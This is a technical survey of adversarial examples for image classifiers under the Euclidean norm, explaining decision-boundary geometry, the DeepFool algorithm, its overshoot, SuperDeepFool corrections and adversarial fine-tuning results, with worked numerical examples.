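# Adversarial examples under the Euclidean metric: closest-boundary attacks, DeepFool and universal perturbations

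## Decision boundaries and the distance to them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it a different label. Most of the research uses photographs. In an example from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a network labels a picture "whale" but changes the label to "turtle" when a faint pattern is added, although the two images look the same to a person. The problem matters in practice when someone gains from a wrong label, as when a classifier labels malware as a harmless file. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still describes mitigation as a challenge in its taxonomy of attacks, because the defences that withstand attacks reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

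A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and adversarial examples can also be used to measure how far an input is from the edge of its region. The distance is the length of the smallest change that alters the input's label. This geometric interpretation is the main reason for using Euclidean distance. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) concede in *SuperDeepFool* that an attacker limited by Euclidean distance is not very realistic for images, but they defend the measure as a basic case that researchers can study both theoretically and experimentally.

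### Scores, regions and boundaries

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) per pixel for a colour one. If the list has d entries, the image is a point x in d-dimensional space. A classifier with C labels is a function f that turns x into C scores, f₁(x) to f_C(x), and the predicted label k(x) is the one with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points at which two labels tie for the highest score.

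Near such a tie, only two scores matter. Let i be the current label and j the other label, and write F(x) = f_j(x) − f_i(x). F is negative where i has the higher score, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. The gradient ∇F(x) is a list of d slopes, one for each entry of x, and points in the direction in which F rises fastest. Since F stays at zero along the boundary, the gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, a direction called the boundary normal. For a neural network, the procedure that computes slopes during training also computes this gradient quickly.

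A perturbation r is a list of d changes, and its Euclidean norm ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing one entry by 1 gives a norm of 1, as does changing a hundred entries by 0.1 each. A perturbation spread over a whole image can therefore have a large norm even if no single pixel changes much.

### The minimal perturbation

The minimal perturbation r* of an input x is the shortest r for which the label of x + r differs from that of x. Its length is

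Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

Strictly, a point exactly on the boundary is a tie between classes, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, count a perturbation that reaches the boundary as changing the label. In practice, extending the perturbation very slightly moves the point across.

Published definitions differ in two details that affect the distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares the new label with the true label instead of the predicted one, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. It also requires every pixel of x + r to stay within its legal range. The formula above has no such limit, and adding one can increase the distance but never reduce it, because it rules out some perturbations.

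No formula gives r* for a neural network, so researchers search for it step by step. A successful search returns a perturbation that changes the predicted class, but it may not be the shortest one. Its length is therefore an upper bound on Δ(x).

### Two discoveries and two kinds of attack

Deliberate evasion of classifiers is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to attack more complex classifiers.

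*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) came from computer security. Its attack followed the gradient to lower a classifier's score for "malicious", and pulled the input back whenever it moved beyond a set distance from the original. The attack turned a handwritten 3 into an image that a classifier labelled a 7. On PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, partly because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, which caused the descent to stall.

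The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the closest image to x that a network would give a chosen label, with all pixels within their legal range. They approximated the answer by penalising the length of the perturbation. According to Biggio and Roli, the group had expected visible changes to the background or the objects. Instead, they found a hardly perceptible perturbation for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and called the resulting images "adversarial examples".

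The two projects correspond to two kinds of attack still in use. A fixed-budget attack looks for any misclassified input within a given distance of the original, usually by maximizing the classifier's error. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes each input misclassified. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, notes that the minimum-norm problem is harder because the attack must both find a misclassified input and shrink its distance from the original, and the condition that the label has changed has no useful gradient.

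The choice between a minimum-norm attack and a high-confidence one depends on the purpose. Biggio and colleagues saw little point in an attack that only just crosses the boundary, since a defender can defeat it by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli recommend high-confidence attacks for judging security and minimal ones for studying sensitivity. A minimum-norm attack also yields a distance for each input, and the share of correctly classified inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives it at only one. Because the distances are upper bounds, a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy.

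Attacks also differ in how much access to the network they require. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full access and can compute gradients. An outsider may receive only the scores, or only the winning label. Labels alone are still enough to determine where the boundary lies. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a formulation in which g(v) is the distance from x to the boundary along a direction v. An attacker can estimate g(v) by trying points along the line and noting where the label changes. The smallest value of g over all directions is Δ(x), so the hard part is choosing the direction.

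### Where the minimal perturbation ends and which way it points

If the boundary is smooth around its nearest point and the pixel limits do not bind there, then x + r* lies on the boundary and r* is parallel to the boundary normal at that point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues build their method on these two properties.

The smallest perturbation r* ends on the boundary because, if x + r* lay beyond it, the straight path from x would have crossed the boundary earlier, and stopping at the crossing would give a shorter perturbation. It is also perpendicular to the boundary. If a ball around x grows until it first touches the boundary, the two share a tangent plane at the point of contact. The ball's radius to that point is r*, and a radius is perpendicular to the tangent plane where it meets the ball's surface. Therefore r* = λ∇F(x + r*) for some number λ.

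The gradient in that equation is evaluated at the nearest boundary point, which is unknown at the start. On a curved boundary, it differs from the gradient at x, so a single step along the gradient at x generally misses the nearest point.

Limits on pixel values can prevent the smallest perturbation from aligning with the boundary's normal. A fully white pixel cannot become brighter, so if moving along the normal would brighten it, the smallest allowed perturbation has to point in a different direction.

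The two properties also do not guarantee that a perturbation is minimal. Suppose a point lies 1 unit from the centre of a circular region of radius 3. The nearest boundary point is 2 units away. The boundary point on the opposite side is 4 units away, but the path to it also ends on the boundary and runs parallel to the normal there. An attack that returned this path would report twice the true distance.

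### The cost of moving in the wrong direction

For a flat boundary, the calculation is exact. Let F(x) = w · x + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The normal is w everywhere, and a step of length 1 along it changes F by ‖w‖, so the distance to the boundary is R = |F(x)| / ‖w‖. The minimal perturbation is r* = −F(x) w / ‖w‖². Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues base their attack on this formula.

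Now move from x in some other direction, at an angle θ to the normal. A step of length t brings x closer to the boundary by only t cos θ. Crossing requires t cos θ = R, so the cost is

t = R / cos θ.

At 60 degrees the perturbation must be twice as long as the minimal one. At 90 degrees the path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it.

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the normal. Let v be a random direction of length 1, and choose axes so that the first one runs along the normal, which makes cos θ the first entry of v. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. A typical size for cos θ is therefore 1/√d, so the distance to the boundary along a random direction is typically on the order of √d × R.

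A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, and √d is about 388. A typical random direction lies about 89.85 degrees from the normal. Along half of all random lines through x, the boundary is more than about 575 R away, even if the attacker may go either way.

This arithmetic explains why random noise causes far fewer errors than smaller adversarial changes, a contrast that puzzled early researchers. Szegedy and colleagues attacked two small networks that classify handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused errors on every image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused none, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images or fewer. A flat boundary can produce this contrast without the rare "pockets" that they suggested adversarial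 examples occupy and random sampling hardly ever hits. Although half of the space lies beyond a flat boundary, a random perturbation ten times as long as the minimal one crosses it only if cos θ exceeds 0.1, which for the 224 × 224 image is 39 standard deviations above the average.

Random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a label, and how much larger depends on how often it has to succeed. For a linear classifier with d = 2,500 (√d = 50), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found a factor of at least 15 in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They tolerated a 1% chance of a changed label, so their factor reflects the luckiest draws of noise rather than a typical draw.

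Real networks have curved boundaries, but the √d rule holds only if the boundaries are very nearly flat. Over a sideways distance of √d × R, a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius ρ departs from its tangent plane by about dR²/(2ρ). For the 224 × 224 image, this departure stays below R only if ρ is more than about 75,000 times R. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries requires ρ to be at least ten times larger still, though this condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

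They tested a milder form of the rule. If an attacker may search freely within a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation should have length √(d/m) × R, which is ten times the minimal length when m is 1% of d. On four image networks of the time, with 1,000 images each, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces as small as 1% of d. The agreement is impressive, but a single random direction would test the assumption of a flat boundary much more severely than a subspace of that size. Also, because they estimated both lengths with a method similar to DeepFool, an error common to the two would cancel in the ratio. To examine the curvature itself, they relied on two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked almost straight except where a third label met the other two.

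### Units of length

Published distances are hard to compare because researchers measure pixels on two scales. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. The same change to an image therefore has a Euclidean length 255 times greater on the first scale than on the second. Biggio and Roli, for example, report that changes to a photograph of a detergent bottle became barely visible at lengths of 150 to 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.6 to 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale. They add that these lengths depend on image size, since the same change per pixel produces a greater length when there are more pixels.

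Two other conventions remove part of this dependence. Szegedy and colleagues divide ‖r‖ by the square root of the number of entries, which gives a typical change per entry. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the relative norm ‖r‖/‖x‖, the length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image. This fraction is the same on both pixel scales, but it depends on where zero lies. Subtracting an average image first makes ‖x‖ smaller and the fraction larger.

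For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of 2014, they found an average relative norm of 0.0019. Take a 224 × 224 colour image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 on the smaller scale, so that ‖x‖ is about 194. The same perturbation then has four different descriptions:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Relative norm | 0.0019 |
| Euclidean length, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Euclidean length, pixels from 0 to 255 | 94 |
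| Typical change per entry, pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.24 |

A typical change of a quarter of one grey level is invisible. A random perturbation 388 times as long would have about three quarters of the image's length and would be easy to see.

When a camera rounds its measurements to whole grey levels, the typical error is about 0.29 levels per entry, which gives a total error of Euclidean length about 112 for this image. That is longer than the adversarial perturbation in the table, yet rounding hardly ever changes a label, because its errors have no particular relation to the boundary normal. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extends the √d rule to several kinds of random noise and uses it to derive this high tolerance of rounding.

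## DeepFool: repeated projection onto a linearised boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, starts with the gradient at the input because the nearest boundary point is not yet known. The attack replaces the classifier with a linear one that has the same value and gradient at the input, moves to the linear classifier's boundary, and repeats the calculation from the new point.

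### The exact answer for a linear classifier

When the sign of a single score f(x) = w · x + b decides between two classes, the boundary is flat, and the minimal perturbation is the one given in the previous section:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

Adding r projects x at right angles onto the boundary. No shorter perturbation reaches the boundary, because a perturbation must change the score by |f(x)| to get there, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes the score by at most ‖w‖ times its length. With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x at the origin, the score is −10 and ‖w‖ is 5, so r = 10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Multiplying the score by a nonzero constant does not change r, because the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor.

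### The iteration for a curved boundary

A neural network's score is not linear, but close to a point x_t it is roughly f(x_t) + ∇f(x_t) · r. Setting this expression to zero and applying the linear formula gives the step

r_t = −f(x_t) ∇f(x_t) / ‖∇f(x_t)‖².

DeepFool adds the step to x_t, computes the score and gradient at the new point, and continues until the label changes. It then sums the steps and multiplies the result by 1.02 to get the perturbation.

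A small example shows why the extra 2% is necessary. Suppose the input is a point in the plane, its label depends on whether it lies inside a circle of radius 2, and f is 4 minus the squared distance from the centre. At 4 units from the centre, the score is −12 and the gradient has length 8, so the first step moves the point 1.5 units inwards, to 2.5. The next two steps take it to 2.05 and 2.0006. In exact arithmetic, the point keeps approaching the circle but never crosses it. Multiplying the total movement by 1.02 puts the point 1.96 units from the centre, just inside the circle.

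The published algorithm has no stopping rule for such a case, so programmers have added their own. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, allows at most 50 steps, adds 0.00001 to the score gap so that each step goes slightly past the estimated boundary, and multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. *deepfool.py*, a third-party version on GitHub, applies this factor inside the loop and checks the label after adding the enlarged perturbation. The two versions can therefore give slightly different distances for the same input. For the circle, the perturbation has a length of 2.04 in CleverHans and about 2.00 in *deepfool.py*.

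### Newton's method with one equation and many unknowns

Newton's method solves f(x) = 0 in one variable by following the tangent line to where it reaches zero, which gives the update x − f(x)/f′(x). DeepFool's step reduces to this formula when the input has only one entry. With d entries, the single linearised equation has a hyperplane of solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their two-class algorithm is the existing normal flow method. The version in *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) repeats the same step until the steps become shorter than a chosen threshold, whereas DeepFool stops once the label has changed.

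The connection explains why so few steps are usually enough. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, consider a ball around the starting point in which the gradient has length at least μ and changes by at most L per unit of distance. While the iteration stays inside this ball, a full step from a score of size u leaves a score of size at most Lu² / (2μ²). Because this bound depends on u², the score shrinks very quickly once it is small. In the circle example it falls from 12 to 2.25, 0.20 and 0.002. The iteration is guaranteed to converge if L|f(x₀)| is less than 2μ² at the start and the ball is large enough to contain the whole path.

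These conditions ensure that the iteration reaches the boundary, but not necessarily at the nearest point. Polyak and Tremba say so and list a method for finding the closest solution among the problems for future research.

Many networks also violate the smoothness condition. Their units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, and no finite L satisfies the condition. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) extends the analysis to functions with such jumps in their gradients. The method's iterates approach the set of solutions but may not converge to a single point, because each linearised equation has many solutions.

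Flat regions cause a different difficulty, because the step length |f| / ‖∇f‖ becomes very large where the gradient is small, and a linear approximation is of little use over such a distance. Polyak and Tremba shorten the step whenever ‖∇f‖² is less than L|f|, whereas DeepFool always takes the full step. In the tests of *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), DeepFool's results were close to those of the best attacks, but it did not succeed on every image.

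For the same reason, it matters which scores the attacker uses. Most classification networks end with a softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax doesn't move the boundary, but it makes the function almost flat far from it. If two classes have linear scores that differ by g, their probabilities differ by tanh(g/2), and a DeepFool step based on the probabilities is sinh(g)/g times as long as the correct one. When the network gives its top label a probability of 99.3%, g is 5 and the step is 15 times the correct length. The *deepfool.py* file on GitHub therefore specifies the scores before the softmax. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses DeepFool with the original 2% overshoot to push images towards the boundary, but its algorithm as printed takes probabilities.

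### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes, a boundary separates the current label from each of the others. The full algorithm estimates the distance to each boundary and moves towards the nearest one. Let i be the label of the original input x.

1. Set x₀ = x and t = 0.
2. For every other class j, compute the score gap g_j = f_j(x_t) − f_i(x_t) and the gradient difference w_j = ∇f_j(x_t) − ∇f_i(x_t).
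3. Divide the size of each gap by the norm of the gradient difference, |g_j| / ‖w_j‖, and let l be the class with the smallest result.
4. Compute the step r_t = |g_l| w_l / ‖w_l‖².
5. Set x_{t+1} = x_t + r_t. If the label is still i, increase t by 1 and return to line 2.
6. Add up all the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02.

For linear scores, a single step gives the exact answer, because the region with label i is a polyhedron (a shape with flat faces) and the shortest way out is straight through the nearest face. For a network, the polyhedron is only an approximation, and the algorithm builds a new one at each step, so the class l can change between steps.

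The division in line 3 matters because the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose an input has two entries, x and y, and three classes have scores 2, 1 + x and 4y. At the origin the scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the input belongs to the first class and the second class is the runner-up.

| Rival class | Score gap | Gradient difference | Norm | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
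| Second | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.5 |

The third class is further behind than the runner-up, but its score rises four times as fast, so DeepFool selects it. The step is 2 × (0, 4) / 16 = (0, 0.5), which gives a tie at a score of 2. Multiplying the step by 1.02 gives (0, 0.51), where the third class has the highest score, 2.04. Targeting the runner-up would require a perturbation twice as long.

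Examining every rival takes a lot of computation when there are many labels, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet classifiers, because each rival requires its own gradient. By default, CleverHans checks only the ten highest-scoring classes, which leaves nine rivals. This greatly reduces the computation, but it misses the nearest boundary if that boundary belongs to a class outside the top ten.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy, since it takes the best immediate step at each point, and they do not claim that it finds the minimal perturbation. The attacker also cannot choose the new label, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. Later attacks can target a chosen label even when any wrong label would suffice. For example, Scionis and colleagues steer some of their searches towards a chosen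 class but accept any misclassification found on the way.

Other methods use DeepFool as a component, including the first algorithm for universal perturbations. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses it in a defence. After a detector flags an input as adversarial, the defence attacks that input again to push it out of the region of its false label.

### Other norms

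The same derivation works for other p-norms. The p-norm of r is the p-th root of the sum of |r_k|^p over its entries r_k, and p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm. Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, and the distance to a flat boundary is the score gap divided by the q-norm of the gradient difference, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Under the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change to any entry, the shortest step changes every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope. If the norm is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the shortest step changes only the entry with the steepest slope. For the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a score of −10, the shortest perturbation is (1.43, 1.43) under the maximum norm, (0, 2.5) under the sum and (1.2, 1.6) under the Euclidean norm.

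### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They compared it with the penalised search of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's training error. The table gives the average relative norm of the perturbations and the computing time per image.

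| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalised search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
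| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The running times for the first four networks come from a 2015 laptop, and those for the ImageNet networks come from a modest graphics card. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those of the penalised search, and it was more than 30 times faster. The speed was the greater advance because it made measuring distances on ImageNet practical for the first time.

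The gap was much larger with the fast gradient sign method, whose perturbations for GoogLeNet were 25 times as long as DeepFool's. Much of this difference comes from how the group ran the comparison.

The sign step suits the maximum norm, as the previous subsection showed, but the table measures Euclidean length. Changing all d entries by ε produces a length of ε√d, and some of that length comes from pixels that hardly affect the score. If the classifier were linear and the entries of its gradient followed a bell curve, the sign step would be about 1.25 times as long as the minimal perturbation. The ratio is larger when a few pixels dominate the gradient. The group repeated the test on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under the maximum norm, using the version of DeepFool for that norm. The sign step's perturbations were then 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5.2 times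 under the Euclidean norm.

The step size also inflated the figure. The group used one value of ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that left 90% of the images misclassified, so an image very close to the boundary was perturbed as much as one that was hard to attack. DeepFool instead stopped separately for each image.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead searched for the smallest successful step on each image. On three ImageNet networks, the median length for the fast gradient method was between 2.3 and 4.3 times DeepFool's. These figures cannot be used directly to correct the GoogLeNet result, because the networks were different and a median is less sensitive to extreme cases than an average. However, they suggest that a factor of 25 greatly overstates the difference between the two methods.

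### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

The group then tested whether training a network on its own adversarial examples makes it more robust. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through a perturbed version of its training set, at half the previous learning rate. They computed the perturbed images once and reused them in every pass. For comparison, they did the same with fast gradient sign examples and with the original images.

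Training on DeepFool examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for NIN. Much of the gain came in the first pass. The error on ordinary test images fell slightly. Training on fast gradient sign examples raised this error for every network and in some cases reduced the distance to the boundary.

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool examples | After fast gradient sign examples |
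|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Five further passes through the original images left the errors unchanged, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that training on fast gradient sign perturbations did harm because the perturbations were too long. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before training, which changed their length but not their direction. Training on the longer perturbations made the network less robust. In one of their pictures, an enlarged perturbation makes a handwritten 1 look like a 7, so training the network to classify it as a 1 uses a wrong label.

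Training on long perturbations can do harm even when the label remains correct. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved in *MMA Training* that reducing the network's error at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, moves the boundary away from the input. This guarantee does not extend to points further out. Suppose that, at distance t from the input along some line, the wrong label's score exceeds the right label's by t − 1, so that the boundary is at t = 1. Training at t = 3 might change this difference to 0.6t − 0.5. The difference at t = 3 then falls from 2 to 1.3, which is an improvement, but the boundary moves inwards to t ≈ 0.83.

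Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this analysis. A network trained from the start on perturbations of up to 24 grey levels in the maximum norm reached about 11% accuracy on clean images, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. When they increased the limit gradually from zero, the accuracy was 58%.

### What other attacks found

In 2015 the group used DeepFool itself to measure the gain in robustness. DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, so a larger distance could mean either that the boundary had moved farther away or that the attack had become worse at finding it. On one MNIST network with robust training, DeepFool's median distance was 5.31, while the best attack Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried found a median of 1.26.

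Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, repeated the 2015 recipe with a fixed set of DeepFool examples. They tested the resulting networks with two other attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is a slower search for the minimal perturbation, and projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps within a fixed budget. That budget was 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each table entry shows the value before and after fine-tuning, and distances are average Euclidean lengths.

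| Network | Distance by DeepFool | Distance by Carlini–Wagner | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.81 → 1.17 | 0.84 → 1.17 | 1.2% → 4.1% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.48 → 1.90 | 1.40 → 1.71 | 26.2% → 50.7% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 21.3% → 27.1% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.41 → 0.48 | 34.4% → 45.5% |

All three measures improved on all four networks, so the benefit was not merely an artefact of testing with DeepFool. The benefit was smaller under the Carlini–Wagner attack (7% to 39%) than under DeepFool (17% to 44%). On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner distances are longer than DeepFool's, which makes them the looser bound there. The fully connected network still misclassified 96% of the images under projected gradient descent, even though its average distance had risen by about 40%.

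A likely weakness of the recipe is that the training images never change. As the network learns, its boundary moves, and the old perturbations no longer lead to the nearest boundary point. Yan and colleagues instead made the length of the current DeepFool perturbation part of the training objective, which meant computing how each weight affected that length. The fully connected network then classified 33% of the images correctly under projected gradient descent, and its Carlini–Wagner distance rose to 1.58. Ding and colleagues nevertheless judged that methods that use linear estimates to enlarge the distance to the boundary had not achieved strong robustness, which they attributed to the estimates' dependence on local information.

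Better attacks later made training on near-minimal perturbations much more effective. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs on ordinary images, then for another 60 on examples from their improved version of DeepFool. Under the strongest of the five attacks they used, the median distance to the boundary was 1.01, compared with 0.09 for the same architecture with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network classified 90.8% of clean images correctly.

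## Why DeepFool overshoots and how later versions correct it

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. It uses an inexact linear approximation to set the length of its last step, so that step can move the image well past the boundary, and the algorithm doesn't move it back.

The direction of the perturbation can also be wrong. Each step goes to the nearest point on the current linear boundary, regardless of where the original image was. The steps follow gradients at different places, so their sum need not be parallel to the boundary normal where the path ends. If the boundary is curved, even a single step can point the wrong way because it follows the gradient at the original image.

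Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identified both problems and a third. DeepFool computes its step as if pixels could take any value, then clips the result to the legal range, so the clipped image may no longer lie on the linear boundary. They corrected DeepFool one piece at a time on an MNIST network with adversarial training, using the maximum norm. Pulling each step towards the original image gave smaller perturbations, as did moving back towards the original after each success and continuing the search.

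They also measured how far off DeepFool was under the Euclidean norm on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five perturbation sizes each. DeepFool's estimates of robust accuracy averaged 56.1%, compared with 35.6% for their own attack, FAB, with 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's estimate was 91.4 percentage points above that of the best attack, so DeepFool alone would have made an almost completely vulnerable network look robust at that perturbation size.

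### Testing the length and the direction

A minimal perturbation ends on the boundary, so shortening it at all should restore the original label. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by factors between 0 and 1 and recorded how many still changed the label. The share fell sharply only at a factor of about 0.9. DeepFool deliberately enlarges its perturbations by 2%, which explains the range from 1 down to 0.98, but not the range from 0.98 down to 0.9.

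To test the direction of each perturbation, they measured the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient at the perturbed image. The cosine should be 1 for a minimal perturbation on a smooth boundary. The table gives the cosines and corresponding angles for DeepFool and their corrected version, SuperDeepFool, on three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 (27°) | 0.92 (23°) |
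| ResNet-18 | 0.14 (82°) | 0.72 (44°) |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 (78°) | 0.80 (37°) |

On LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, DeepFool's perturbations are fairly close to perpendicular to the boundary, but on the two modern networks they run almost parallel to it. They are still much better aligned with the boundary's normal than random directions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the normal in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

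These cosines do not directly measure excess length. On a flat boundary, a cosine of 0.21 would mean that a perturbation was nearly five times too long, but on WRN-28-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times as long as SuperDeepFool's, so the boundary cannot be close to flat over such distances. The cosines may also partly reflect overshoot, because the group took the gradient at the end of the full perturbation. In a separate test on ResNet-18, they first shortened each perturbation until it ended on the boundary, and many of DeepFool's cosines were still well below 1.

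SuperDeepFool also fails the test. Its 44-degree angle would rule out a true minimum on a smooth boundary, but real boundaries can have creases where the normal changes abruptly.

### Projecting again from the original image

SuperDeepFool uses DeepFool to reach a misclassified point x̃ and then corrects the direction of the perturbation. Since x̃ is usually closer to the boundary than the original image x₀ is, the gradient at x̃ should be a better estimate of the boundary's normal than the gradient at x₀. The attack approximates the boundary by the plane through x̃ perpendicular to this gradient, and finds the point on that plane nearest to x₀.

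1. Set x = x₀.
2. Run DeepFool from x until it reaches a point x̃ with a different label l.
3. Compute the gradient difference w = ∇f_l(x̃) − ∇f_i(x̃).
4. Replace x with x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖²) w.
5. If x has label i, return to line 2. Otherwise continue.
6. Search along the line from x₀ to x for the point where the label changes.

Line 4 makes the perturbation parallel to w and multiplies its length by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the old perturbation and w. The projection therefore never lengthens the perturbation, but it can move the point back into the original region, and DeepFool then has to run again. The search in line 6 needs only the network's scores, which take less computation than gradients.

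The group also tried other schedules on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone gave a median perturbation length of 0.15 with 14 gradient computations. Alternating single DeepFool steps with single projections gave 0.13 with 22 gradient computations, while following each step with three projections gave 0.14 with 26. Taking three DeepFool steps per projection gave 0.11 with 30, and running DeepFool until the label changed before projecting gave 0.10 with 32. The group speculates that repeated projections undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

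### An example with an ellipse

Suppose the sign of f(x, y) = 4 − x² − 4y² decides the label, so that the boundary is an ellipse, and the input is the point (1, 0.4) inside it. The score there is 2.36 and the gradient is (−2, −3.2), which has a squared length of 14.24. DeepFool's first step is

2.36 × (2, 3.2) / 14.24 = (0.331, 0.530).

This takes the point to (1.331, 0.930), where the score is −1.235 instead of the zero that the linear approximation predicted. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops.

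The gradient at the new point is (−2.663, −7.443). Projecting the perturbation onto it gives (0.206, 0.575). The table shows the results without DeepFool's 2% enlargement.

| Method | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (1.331, 0.930) | 0.625 |
| DeepFool, then a search back along its line | (1.240, 0.784) | 0.453 |
| DeepFool, then one projection | (1.206, 0.975) | 0.611 |
| One projection, then a search back | (1.150, 0.818) | 0.444 |
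| True nearest boundary point | (1.147, 0.819) | 0.444 |

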